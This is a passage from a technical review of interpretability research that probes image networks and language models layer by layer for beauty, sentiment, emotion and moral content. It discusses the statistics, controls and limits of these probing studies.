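| Mean | | 13 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

In most collections, prediction improved up to about layer 13 and then got worse. It peaked at layers 15 or 16 only for ratings that no layer predicted well. Layer 13 is late in the network if one counts only the convolutional layers (a relative depth of 0.81), but only somewhat past the middle if one includes the three fully connected layers above them (0.68).

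Bartho and colleagues suggest that layer 13 does best because it combines information about a picture's content with information about its visual properties. In the two collections they checked, the network's ability to classify content kept improving up to layer 16. But it began to lose information about visual properties such as contrast and complexity around layer 13. VGG19 has no residual stream, so a layer can't recover information that the previous layer has lost.

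The hand-made statistics did about as well as the best layer, explaining 12 percent of the variance on average against 11 percent for layer 13. Together they explained 17 percent, so they overlap only partly. Some of the most consistent statistics have little to do with beauty. Larger and wider images received higher ratings, perhaps because they look sharper and fill more of a screen. VGG19's input contains little information about original size or width, since the researchers had to scale every image to the same square first. The ratings are also noisy, with a correlation of only 0.49 between the two sets for the EVA photographs.

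### Arousal, valence and beauty

Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, ran a much larger survey. They fitted a separate linear regression at every layer of 180 networks to predict people's average ratings of images. One set of 900 photographs, OASIS, has ratings of arousal, valence and beauty. A second set, which includes artworks, faces and landscapes, has ratings of beauty only. Because even average ratings contain some noise, the team divided the squared correlation between predicted and actual ratings by the square of the ratings' own reliability:

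explained share = r(y, ŷ)² / r(split)²

Here y stands for the actual ratings and ŷ for the predicted ones. To get r(split), the team repeatedly divided the raters into two halves, correlated the halves' average ratings, and corrected for the smaller number of raters in each half. These are the averages for the 72 networks that had learned object recognition on ImageNet:

| Ratings | Correlation | Explained share | Relative depth of best layer |
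|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal, OASIS | 0.688 | 0.511 | 0.934 |
| Valence, OASIS | 0.663 | 0.450 | 0.955 |
| Beauty, OASIS | 0.746 | 0.570 | 0.956 |
| Beauty, second set | 0.671 | 0.607 | 0.887 |

Accuracy rose almost steadily with depth, and the correlation was 0.42 higher at the last layer than at the first. The best purely visual network explained 73 percent of the explainable variance. No network with random weights beat its trained counterpart on any rating, so the architecture alone cannot explain the result. Networks trained on ImageNet pictures without labels did as well as those trained to name objects (average correlations of 0.688 and 0.685), so explicit labels are unnecessary. Conwell and colleagues point out, however, that networks trained without labels may still learn the categories implicitly.

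The survey and the VGG19 study disagree about the last layers. For OASIS beauty ratings, the VGG19 regression explained 17 percent of the variance at layer 14 and only 1 percent at layer 16. Much of the disagreement probably arises because Conwell and colleagues kept up to 5,830 dimensions per layer as predictors, whereas Bartho and colleagues kept 20. In a layer that mainly separates kinds of object, the 20 largest directions may leave out most of what distinguishes a beautiful beach from an ugly one, so the compression may account for part of the fall after layer 13. Conwell and colleagues also counted every operation as a layer, up to the final category scores, which pushes their depths toward 1.

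Valence was the hardest of the three ratings to predict. The average network came closer to the group's beauty ratings than 74 percent of individual raters did, but it outperformed only 17 percent of them on valence. Averaged over all three ratings, photographs of people were the least predictable and landscapes the most. One plausible reason is that the emotional tone of a photograph of people depends on what they are doing to each other, which recognising objects doesn't reveal.

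### Emotion categories

EmoNet was an earlier attempt to get emotions directly from an image network. Philip Kragel adapted AlexNet, an object-recognition network, to sort images into 20 emotion categories, according to a University of Colorado Boulder press release (2019). Kragel, Reddan and colleagues (2019) report in *Emotion schemas are embedded in the human visual system* that EmoNet accurately identified 11 of them. They validated it on more than 25,000 images and movies and found that image content was enough to predict the category and valence of human emotion ratings. It was over 95 percent accurate for photographs that evoke craving or sexual desire but had more trouble with confusion, awe and surprise, according to Medical Xpress (2019). It predicted anxiety when shown a plain black screen.

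Kragel and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on each of several layers. These classifiers could distinguish emotions at different depths, especially in the deeper layers. In *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024) examined individual filters in VGG-16, a 16-layer object-recognition network, using greyscale versions of two standard sets of emotional photographs. They called a filter selective for pleasant, neutral or unpleasant images if it responded most strongly to the same category in both sets. Every convolutional layer had such filters, and their preference grew stronger with depth. In an untrained network, the preference was weak and showed no clear trend across layers.

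Most of the evidence from image networks is correlational, but Liu and colleagues also intervened. They replaced the network's object-recognition output with a small emotion classifier, trained only this new layer, and then silenced the selective filters one layer at a time. For unpleasant images in one of the sets, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.62 to as low as 0.13. Silencing the same number of random filters had almost no effect. Performance fell most when they silenced selective filters in the deeper layers.

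The experiment shows that the new classifier relied on these filters, but not that VGG-16 had been using them to evaluate anything, because the researchers added the emotion output themselves. A filter that responds to snakes would help such a classifier detect unpleasant images, and silencing it would make the classifier less accurate. Liu and colleagues did find that filters responded more to emotion categories than to object categories, which counts against this explanation. They call this analysis preliminary because their sets contain few images of each kind of object.

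### Ingredients of value

A linear probe could predict real ratings of beauty even if the network does not represent beauty, because the probe can combine other features itself. For example, a late layer of an ImageNet network contains good information about horses and perhaps some about colour. A regression on that layer could therefore predict quite well the ratings of a critic who loves blue, dislikes horses and cares about nothing else. But the critic's preferences would come from the regression's weights, so the prediction would not show that the network represents them.

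Several results favour the view that the networks contain features from which beauty can be predicted, rather than a single value axis. Conwell and colleagues also fitted regressions to the ratings of individual people. Using the same layers with new weights for each person, they could predict many different tastes, with an average correlation of 0.43 for beauty. A single value axis would presumably fit people with typical taste and fail for the rest. The networks did predict typical raters better, so such an axis remains possible, but a shared set of features explains both findings.

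Transfer between kinds of image was also weak. In the second set of images, the average correlation for the beauty of faces was 0.88 when the team fitted and tested the regression on faces. When they applied the face regression to the OASIS photographs, the correlation dropped to 0.06. Regressions fitted to landscapes did better, at 0.31. The directions that the regression found for beauty in faces are evidently not the ones that predict beauty in scenes such as beaches. A common axis could still exist, because fitting a regression only to faces does not favor that axis over features specific to faces. A fairer test would fit one regression to every kind of image except faces and then test it on faces.

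A property of a network can predict how much people like an image without the network representing that property. *Less is more*, a 2025 study, found that people like images less when more units in a trained network are active, and interpreted this as a preference for images that take less energy to process. But the total number of active units is a property of the whole network, and no later layer has to use it.

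A useful control would be to compare human ratings with artificial ones. Researchers could label the objects, colours and composition of each image, compute ratings by giving these features random weights, and add enough noise to make the results as reliable as human ratings. They would then run the same regression on both sets of ratings at every layer. If human ratings were no easier to predict than the artificial ones, successful decoding would be evidence only that the network encodes the features that ratings depend on. If human ratings were easier to predict, the result would be harder to interpret, because people may simply care about the features that networks encode best, such as faces and scenery.

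A more decisive test, adapted from an experiment that Iigaya and colleagues propose for the brain, would change an image's value while keeping its objects and colours the same. Two photographs might show the same kitchen, people and knife, with the knife cutting bread in one and pointing at someone in the other. A regression fitted to ordinary photographs should score the two alike if it merely adds up objects and colours. If it gave the more negative photograph the lower score in many different pairs, without refitting, that would be good evidence that the layer represents something closer to valence itself.

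Purely visual networks also cannot account for context outside the image. A viewer who learns that the smiling man in a portrait is a murderer may like the portrait less. A feedforward image network computes every layer from the pixels alone, so its activations and the output of any probe applied to them stay the same.

### The top of an image network

An image-recognition network ends at recognition, so a late layer of VGG-16 may correspond to a middle stage in a system that goes on to evaluate images. The late peak may therefore be weaker support for a late hierarchy than it looks. Conwell and colleagues place the feelings that these networks can predict somewhere in the middle of a scale from raw input to judgment. In the fMRI study of paintings, the visual areas likewise carried a weaker signal for liking than the prefrontal areas beyond them.

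CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI that learned to match images with their captions, did better still. Its best image encoder explained 87 percent of the explainable variance in the survey by Conwell and colleagues. Some of this advantage comes from its 400 million training pairs. In a comparison of models trained on the same images, training with captions alone gave only a small and inconsistent gain over purely visual training, while combining the two methods did better than either. Captions can also contain judgments. Representing beauty as well as sunsets helps a network match "a picture of a beautiful sunset" to the right image, so a representation of value is more plausible in CLIP than in an ImageNet network.

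Many current chat models pass the output of an image encoder into a language model, so the encoder's last layer is an intermediate layer of a larger network. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) investigates how such models carry several aesthetic attributes from layer to layer. It cites a 2025 finding that details needed for fine-grained recognition tend to fade in the language layers but remain more stable in the image encoder. If the attributes that contribute to beauty fade in the same way while a judgment of beauty can still be decoded, that would be evidence that the model had combined them. These models also accept text, so researchers can keep the portrait of the smiling man fixed, change only the text about him, and see at which layer the evaluation changes.

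## Sentiment and emotion read from each layer

Conwell and colleagues looked for beauty in image networks by fitting a separate regression at every layer. A layer sweep does the same for sentiment or emotion in a language model. The researcher collects texts with labels such as "positive" and "negative", runs each one through the model and saves the activations after every layer. The researcher then combines each text's activations into one vector per layer, trains a probe at each layer on most of the texts, tests it on the rest and plots accuracy against depth.

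### Last token or average

To get one vector per text, researchers usually take the activations at the last token or average them over all tokens. In most language models, only the last token can draw on the whole text. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues tried both methods in *What are They Thinking?* (2026), using Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, and short texts that did or did not express ambition. Before the first layer, a probe on the last token did little better than the 50 percent expected by chance, because one token's embedding contains no information about the words before it. A probe on the average of all the embeddings was 87 percent accurate. Results were similar for three other concepts, including envy.

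If a last-token curve rises steeply in the first few layers, this may only mean that attention has carried information to the end of the text, and the concept may have been readable from the words all along.

### Onset, peak and plateau

Besides an onset, where accuracy first passes a threshold, and a peak, many accuracy curves have a plateau, a run of layers around the peak that do about equally well. To decide what counts as "about equally well", we need to know how noisy each accuracy is. If a probe has accuracy p on n test texts, then

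standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a probe with 95 percent accuracy on 100 texts, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/100) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. Suppose the probe at layer 12 gets 95 texts right and the probe at layer 15 gets 97. If the probes were tested on separate sets of texts, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.8 points, so a 2-point gap could easily be chance.

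Both probes were tested on the same texts, however, so a paired test, which counts only the texts on which they disagree, is more appropriate. Suppose the layer 15 probe is right about two texts that the layer 12 probe gets wrong, and the reverse never happens. If the probes were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, so two disagreements would favour the same probe half the time. Even if every disagreement favoured layer 15, it would take six to reach the usual threshold for significance (2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03).

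Picking the best layer also introduces a bias, because the highest of 32 noisy accuracies is probably high partly by chance. Researchers can avoid reporting an inflated figure by choosing the layer on one set of texts and measuring accuracy on another. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) took a further precaution when choosing a layer for emotion directions in two Qwen2.5 models. They averaged each layer's scores with those of its neighbours and favoured layers that did well on two different datasets. They chose layer 14 of 24 in the smaller model (a relative depth of 0.58) and layer 18 of 36 in the larger one (0.50).

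### The sentiment direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a single direction for sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of open models. They wrote short film reviews from a template, with either two positive words (such as "incredible" and "enjoyed") or two negative ones. At each layer, they used five methods, including a difference of means and a linear probe, to find a direction in the activations at the adjective. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five methods evidently found much the same direction. The cosine similarities between their results ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical, while a random direction scored less than 0.03.

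A direction that separates adjectives in the first layer may only separate positive words from negative ones. Tigges and colleagues also followed 27 negated words, such as "fail" in "You never fail", through GPT-2 small. According to one of the five methods, the sentiment reading flipped for 96 percent of these words between layers 1 and 10. This fits the idea that single words provide a crude early signal that later layers correct. Directions from the template reviews also had the strongest effect on real review sentences at intermediate layers. The team speculated that the model forms abstract concepts there.

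Attention heads also move sentiment from the words that express it to tokens with no sentiment of their own, such as commas or the word "movie", and other heads then read it from there. Removing the sentiment direction lowered the model's above-chance accuracy on real film reviews by 76 percent, or by 36 percent when it was removed only at commas. Probing only the last token at each layer may therefore detect sentiment at a later layer than the one where it forms.

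### Concept depth

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, proposed that language models acquire simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers. They ran sweeps on nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families, using nine datasets. Four of the datasets concerned emotion in a broad sense: two covered film reviews, one sarcasm and one hate speech. Accuracy on these four rose in the early layers and levelled off by the intermediate ones.

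They define the "jumping point" as the first layer whose accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer before. This rule finds only sudden rises. If accuracy climbed from 0.50 to 0.90 in steps of 0.04, the curve would have no jumping point. Their "converging point" is where accuracy levels off, and it tended to come at a shallower relative depth in larger models of the same family.

The link between complexity and depth is partly circular, because Jin and colleagues count a dataset as easy if probes classify it well in early or middle layers. They also measured difficulty independently by asking three chat models to classify the texts, and the two measures don't always agree. The chat models were right on only 66 percent of the sarcasm texts and 70 percent of the questions that require several steps of reasoning, yet sarcasm counts as easy by the probe measure and the reasoning questions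 count as complex. The study is good evidence that curves differ between datasets, but it doesn't show that abstractness causes the difference.

### Emotion probes in current open models

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, collected about 400,000 short texts in the style of Reddit comments. Some were real comments, and Qwen3-32B rewrote or invented the others. The same model labeled each text as neutral or as one of six emotions. Zhang and Zhong then trained small two-layer probes on the last token at five depths. The table shows the probes' accuracy in percent, where chance is 14.3.

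| Relative depth | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3 | 14.4 |
| 0.25 | 63.6 | 73.6 |
| 0.50 | 72.1 | 77.6 |
| 0.75 | 79.8 | 77.0 |
| 1.00 | 78.8 | 76.7 |

The test set contained roughly 21,000 texts, so the standard error is about 0.3 points. Qwen3-4B's one-point decline at the end is probably real, but it is much smaller than the rise before it. In LLaMA 3.2-3B, accuracy is nearly level from halfway to the end. Zhang and Zhong tested only five depths, so the true peaks could lie between them.

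The main weakness is the lack of a baseline that uses only the words in the texts. Qwen3-32B was instructed to express a particular emotion at a given intensity in many of the texts, which probably produced many obvious emotional words. The accuracy of 64 or 74 percent at a quarter of the depth may therefore depend heavily on vocabulary.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, compared how accurately probes could read emotion from each layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used 4,000 descriptions of situations, each labeled with one of ten emotions, such as "A tornado came through my area last week" ("terrified"). They averaged the activations over all tokens, chose a layer by cross-validation within the training texts and tested that layer's probe once on 800 held-out texts. Cross-validation selected layer 11 of 28, and its probe classified 63.6 percent of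 the held-out texts correctly. Accuracy was about level from layer 8 to layer 17, a relative depth of 0.29 to 0.61, and then declined toward the final layer.

A classifier that saw only which words each text contained reached 54.6 percent, and a probe on the averaged embeddings reached 54.5 percent. The nine-point gain at layer 11 is several standard errors, so it is unlikely to be noise. But chance is 10 percent, so most of the improvement over chance was already available from the words, before the first layer.

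The size of the gain also depended on which emotions the probe had to tell apart:

| Pair | Probe on activations (%) | Words only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Furious and grateful | 98.0 | 87.5 |
| Sad and hopeful | 97.5 | 88.1 |
| Lonely and furious | 98.8 | 92.7 |
| Devastated and sad | 75.5 | 66.7 |
| Angry and furious | 60.9 | 57.2 |
| Afraid and terrified | 60.3 | 61.4 |

The probe separated loneliness from fury, which are both unpleasant, as easily as it separated the emotions in the first two rows, so those rows don't show that the model represents valence especially well. These results suggest that a probe does well when two emotions arise in different kinds of situation, whether or not they differ in valence. Accuracy across ten emotions is therefore a poor measure of how well a probe separates good from bad.

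### How the prompt moves the peak

Earlier studies disagreed about whether emotion is easiest to read in the early or the middle layers. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, suspected that differences in prompts and datasets caused the disagreement. They probed the last token at each layer of five Llama and Gemma models, with and without an instruction to identify the emotion. The table gives the accuracy of their probes for six emotions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (layers numbered 0 to 31).

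| Texts | Instruction | Layer 3 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 | Layer 25 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | None | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Tweets | Identify the emotion | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Descriptions of events | None | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Descriptions of events | Identify the emotion | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Scenarios written by a language model | None | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
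| Scenarios written by a language model | Identify the emotion | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

For tweets without an instruction, accuracy is highest around layers 3 to 7. Adding the instruction moves the peak to layer 25 for the same model and tweets. The scenarios each express one emotion very clearly, and accuracy on them is already high at layer 3.

Maheswaran and Desarkar attribute the late peak to what the model has to produce next, since the later layers need to keep the emotion available only if the model is asked for it. This fits the table, but when they used a longer instruction with the same intent, accuracy on tweets never rose above 0.58, much as if the prompt contained no instruction. Asking for the emotion evidently isn't enough to produce the late peak, and the exact wording or the tokens at the end of the prompt may also matter.

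### Jealousy and early probes

Jealousy depends on how one person's situation compares with another's, so it should be harder to detect from single words. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, studied it in eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They created 200 pairs of short texts for jealousy and for each of two ingredients, the other person's superiority and the activity's importance to the narrator. In one pair, the narrator sings badly at a talent show, and the next performer is either superb or equally bad. As a placebo, they also created pairs that differed in the day of the week.

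Probe accuracy fluctuated sharply in the early layers, rose in the middle layers, and settled near 100 percent in the middle-to-late ones. In some cases it also peaked early, but probes from those early layers did poorly on the activations of later layers. Shou and Guan infer that the early probes may have relied on superficial cues such as sentence length.

An early probe could also fail at later layers because they carry the same information along a different direction, even if the probe had found a real signal. A better check would be to test the early probe at its own layer on new pairs that match in length and vocabulary.

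The design also favours high accuracy in the late layers. Shou and Guan asked the model, for example, whether the other person's advantage was high or low, and read the activations at the token just before the answer. They kept only the pairs that the model judged correctly, so the last layers had to separate "high" from "low". The rise in accuracy in the middle layers is therefore more informative.

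### What a probe can get wrong

Word cues are hard to remove even with careful preparation. Abdelwahab and colleagues had a language model write pairs of texts with the same sentence structure to keep such cues out. In one pair, Jake aims to reach a million followers, while Sarah needs the followers to see something. A word such as "aim" may be enough to identify ambition, which would help explain why the averaged embeddings did so well. Averages worked much less well in stories of 32 sentences where only two expressed the concept, because the other sentences obscured the signal. Probes on the latest token still tracked the concept as it appeared and disappeared.

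Texts with many emotional words can also make every layer look equally good. For such texts, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports peak AUROC scores of at least 0.998 in all six models it covers. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random example of one category above a random example of another, so 1 is perfect. The scores peaked at earlier layers in attention outputs than in MLP outputs, which may mean that attention gathers emotional information before the MLPs process it. But when scores are this close to 1, a difference in the third decimal place can decide which layer is the peak.

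A probe may also fit its training labels even if the network does not represent what they describe. A linear probe with a constant term can fit any division of d + 1 points in d dimensions into two classes, unless the points have some special alignment. The vectors in Llama-3.2-3B have 3,072 dimensions, and Bollepally and colleagues trained on 3,200 texts, so without restrictions a probe could fit almost any two-way labelling of them. High accuracy on the training texts would then be meaningless, so they penalised large weights and tested on other texts.

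Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same in training and testing. "Cat" might always be in class 1 and "run" always in class 0. The network has no reason to represent these classes, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word belongs to which. The useful quantity is then

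selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe has high accuracy but low selectivity, its success may come from memorising words.

Abdelwahab and colleagues used a different control, randomising either the labels or the input tokens during training and then testing the probes on the original test set. Accuracy fell to about 50 percent. Bollepally and colleagues likewise found that shuffling the labels reduced accuracy to 10.6 percent, close to chance. These controls can reveal some errors in the evaluation, but a classifier that relied only on emotional words would also pass them, because it would learn nothing useful from random labels.

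Limiting the size of the probe is more informative, because a probe with few weights has less room to memorise. When Abdelwahab and colleagues compressed the activations at layer 15 of Llama-3-8B from 4,096 numbers to 80, the ambition probe still reached 80 percent, compared with 91 percent for the full version. Much of the signal must therefore be easy to read, though it could still come from individual words.

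A successful probe may read information that the model hardly uses. Khan and colleagues computed directions for eight emotions and used only a text's scores along them to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative. Accuracy was 88.7 percent in the smaller Qwen2.5 model and 90.7 percent in the larger one. They then removed these directions while the model itself classified tweets. Compared with random removals that changed the activations by the same amount, this lowered accuracy by an extra 2.4 percentage points in the smaller model and 1.1 in the larger one. On film reviews, the extra drop was below one point and not statistically significant.

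Emotion vectors can influence a model's behaviour, as researchers at Anthropic showed in a much larger model. In the small Qwen models, however, other directions evidently carry most of the information needed to classify sentiment. Khan and colleagues also intervened at only one layer, and attention may already have copied some of the information elsewhere by that layer.

### From a best layer to a zone

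Broad plateaus make it misleading to report a single best layer. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, proposes to describe a range of layers instead. For two sets of texts A and B, such as positive and negative reviews, Henry measures how far apart they are at each layer:

S(l) = ‖mean(h | A) − mean(h | B)‖ / √(½(V(A) + V(B)))

Here V is the total variance of the activations within a set, so the separation S is the distance between the two averages relative to the scatter around them. Henry also measures coherence, the share of all the variation at a layer that lies along its main direction, and velocity, the change in a smoothed version of S from one layer to the next.

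The method finds the peaks of S and divides the network at the lowest points between them. Each segment is a concept allocation zone. If S has only one peak, the zone covers the entire network. Every layer belongs to some zone, so a layer's membership in one is not evidence that anything important happens there. Each zone has a score for how distinct it is, based on the peak's prominence, the coherence at the peak and the zone's width.

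S requires no training, so it avoids the problem of powerful probes, but it can miss a concept that a probe would find easily. Suppose the means of two sets differ by 2 units along one axis, where each set has a standard deviation of 0.1, and both sets have a standard deviation of 10 along another axis. A probe could separate them perfectly using the first axis, but S would be only about 0.2 because the scatter along the second axis dominates V.

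Henry applied the method to 35 models and seven concepts, including sentiment and moral valence. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, separation peaked at layer 24 for sentiment, layer 23 for moral valence, layer 13 for negation and layer 45 for credibility. In Pythia-1.4B, sentiment peaked at a relative depth of 0.42. These figures are more consistent with evaluative concepts emerging in the middle layers than in the late ones.

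The order of the concepts was less stable. Across 29 base models, the median rank correlation between a model's order and the average order was 0.05, which is almost no agreement. It rose to 0.43 when Henry used each concept's tallest peak rather than its highest-scoring zone. The apparent order thus depends heavily on how one chooses among several peaks.

Henry published seven predictions before the main analysis, and the results confirmed none. One was that shallow peaks would reflect individual words and deep peaks combinations of words, but the directions at both kinds of peak were almost unrelated to the embeddings of relevant words. The score also did not track causal importance, since removing a concept's direction in some high-scoring early zones had a negligible effect. The method therefore describes curves but can't identify the layers a model relies on.

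Henry's companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), adds that a concept's direction may still be turning at the layer where separation is greatest. Henry therefore also took directions from the first layer after a zone, and these worked better than directions from the peak in 341 of 493 concept-model combinations. But they beat a control at a similar depth only 53 percent of the time, so the advantage seems to come from going deeper rather than from waiting for the direction to settle. If directions do turn this much, Shou and Guan's early probes could have failed at later layers even if they didn't rely on superficial cues.

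## Moral content read from each layer

Henry's sweep of GPT-2 XL found moral valence near the middle of the network, next to sentiment. Studies devoted to morality have reported peaks at very different depths, from about a fifth of the way through a model to its final layers, but they don't all measure the same thing. A probe may detect whether a text concerns morality, which kind of moral concern it raises, or whether the act it describes is right or wrong. Only the last of these is an evaluative concept. For example, "The manager paid the women less than the men" and "The manager paid the women as much as the men" both concern morality, and specifically fairness, but they call for opposite verdicts.

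### Moral foundations theory

Most of these studies classify moral concerns using moral foundations theory, which psychologists including Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham developed. According to the theory, human moral judgment draws on several innate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty as a later addition. Care and fairness protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people into groups.

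Other psychologists divide morality differently. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that moral judgments depend largely on perceived harm, and Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues propose seven domains based on forms of cooperation. A revision of moral foundations theory splits fairness into equality and proportionality. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* notes that the division into individual and group concerns also varies across cultures. If a probe fails to separate loyalty from authority at some layer, the reason may be that the model doesn't represent the distinction there or that the distinction itself is poor.

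### Detecting that a text is about morality

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson trained six linear probes at each layer of OLMo-2 1B, one for each moral foundation, including liberty. Each probe was trained to distinguish sentences about its foundation from neutral sentences of similar length, structure and subject matter. All six exceeded 60 percent accuracy at the first layer and reached 100 percent in at least one layer, and the authority probe reached 100 percent in all 16.

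These curves are weak evidence about depth. Each probe was tested on only 16 sentences, and a perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of 79 percent. A probe for care could also succeed by detecting moral content of any kind, or simply emotional content, because all its counterexamples are neutral.

Features that appear to detect moral content may instead respond to a prompt's wording. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga and colleagues found 91 sparse autoencoder features at layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. The moral prompts all ended in "is morally", and the neutral ones ended in phrases such as "is typically". When the team swapped these endings, the features responded to the endings rather than the content. Their average activation fell from 0.150 to 0.007 on moral prompts and rose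 from 0.001 to 0.096 on neutral ones.

The models can still distinguish moral matters from other norms. Liga and colleagues gave 14 models five examples, then asked them whether a phrase was a matter of morality, prudence, manners, taste or evidence. The models' most probable answer matched the human annotations for 81 to 92 percent of the prompts. The information is therefore present by the output, but these features don't reliably show where it forms.

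### Directions from vignettes

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, by Chenxiao Yu and colleagues, is the most extensive study of moral foundations across layers. It covers seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version.

They started from a standard set of one-sentence scenes, such as a girl laughing at another student who has forgotten her lines in a play. With the help of a language model, they expanded the set to about 200 scenes per foundation. They also prepared about 200 breaches of social norms, which are unconventional rather than immoral. At every layer, they computed v, the difference between the mean last-token activation for a foundation's scenes and the mean for the breaches of social norms.

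Both sets describe breaches, so v is not simply a direction from right to wrong. For care, it distinguishes something like cruelty from bad manners. The team scored the scenes' sentiment with a word-based tool. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average was 0.21 for loyalty, −0.19 for authority and 0.01 for social norms, so a shared negative tone is unlikely to explain the directions. But cruelty is usually more serious than bad manners, so v may partly measure seriousness.

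Yu and colleagues tested the directions on ordinary writing, using Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They kept posts with a single, confident label and computed v·h for each. They then used the standardized Wasserstein distance to compare the scores of posts about a foundation with those of a non-moral baseline.

One can picture each group's scores as a pile of sand along a line. The Wasserstein distance W is the average distance that the grains have to travel to turn one pile into the other, if one moves them as efficiently as possible. Dividing by s, the typical spread of scores within a group, gives

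separation = W / s

If the two groups' distributions have the same shape and one is shifted by half a standard deviation, the separation is 0.5. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the distance would tend to grow with depth because activations get larger, even if the groups overlapped just as much.

In the base models, the separation at the best layer was modest, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 across the 35 combinations of model and foundation. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest average, 0.59, with an AUROC of 0.66 (chance is 0.5). But the directions came from tidy one-sentence scenes and were applied to real posts without any adjustment, so partial success here is better evidence of a general representation than perfect accuracy on 16 generated sentences.

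The best-layer figures leave out many failures because the best layer was chosen only from layers where posts about the foundation scored higher than the baseline, as they should. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the order was reversed at a third of the layers on average, but at far fewer after instruction tuning.

In both versions of Qwen2.5-7B, separation grew steadily from the early layers to the end for all five foundations. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct showed the same pattern, as did Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for every foundation except fairness. But in the larger Qwen2.5 models, the order often reversed in the middle layers. The team read only the last token of each post, so part of the rise may come from attention gradually bringing information to the end of the text, as with sentiment. The steady growth may therefore be weaker evidence for a late hierarchy than it appears.

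*Tracing Moral Foundations* tests only whether a post belongs to a category. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) tests something harder, which is whether linear probes can predict how people distribute a text over ten moral categories, with vices and virtues counted separately. Even at the best layer of the best model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes explained only 26 percent of the variance. They did best on care and harm, at 34 percent, and generally predicted vices better than virtues. A model may therefore represent that a text involves cheating at a much earlier layer than it represents the text's full moral profile in a form that a linear probe can read, or it may never represent the full profile in that form.

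### Which autoencoder features match the directions

Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to break the directions down into more specific features. At every fourth layer of four models, they found the ten features whose directions were most similar to v and averaged their cosine similarities with v. A high average means the autoencoder has learned features that resemble the foundation's direction.

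In Llama-3.1-8B, similarity was low in the early layers and peaked at layer 19 of 32. In the instruction-tuned version, it peaked at layer 15. The team sampled only every fourth layer, so layers 15 and 19 are neighbouring measurements, and the true peaks might be closer together or further apart. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a U-shaped profile, with high similarity at layer 3, a dip from layers 7 to 15 and another peak at layer 23 of 28. In the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers, similarity stayed low from layers 7 to 35 and then rose sharply at layer 39.

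The texts that activate these features suggest that many of them represent subject matter. An early feature that matches the authority direction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responds to mentions of governments and national leaders. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, late authority features respond to the founding of institutions. One care feature at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to descriptions of atrocities, but also to the title of Christopher Marlowe's play *The Massacre at Paris*. A text can mention a government or a massacre without judging it, so a peak in similarity does not show where a model makes a moral judgment.

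Autoencoders can also fail to capture whether an act is good or bad. Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of phrases that differ in this respect and measured how much of the resulting difference in activations their 14 autoencoders could reproduce. The median was only 4 percent. Some of these autoencoders were trained on different models and layers from Yu's, but the result suggests that a lack of matching features may not mean a lack of moral information.

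### Steering and the best layer

Yu and colleagues then added the foundation directions to the residual stream while the models answered a moral questionnaire. They tried seven strengths, from −20 to 20 percent of the typical length of the activations at each layer. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, they found a layer where the matching questionnaire score rose almost linearly with the strength (R² of at least 0.90). The exceptions were care and authority in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B.

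This criterion is easier to meet than it sounds. If S is the questionnaire score and α is the strength, then for small pushes

change in S ≈ α (v · ∇S)

where ∇S is the direction in which the score rises fastest at that layer. A small push in almost any direction therefore produces nearly a straight line, and for a random direction the line slopes upwards about half the time. The models have between 28 and 80 layers, so a search through all of them has many chances to find an upward slope. The size of the slope is more informative. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was about six times as large for care as for authority.

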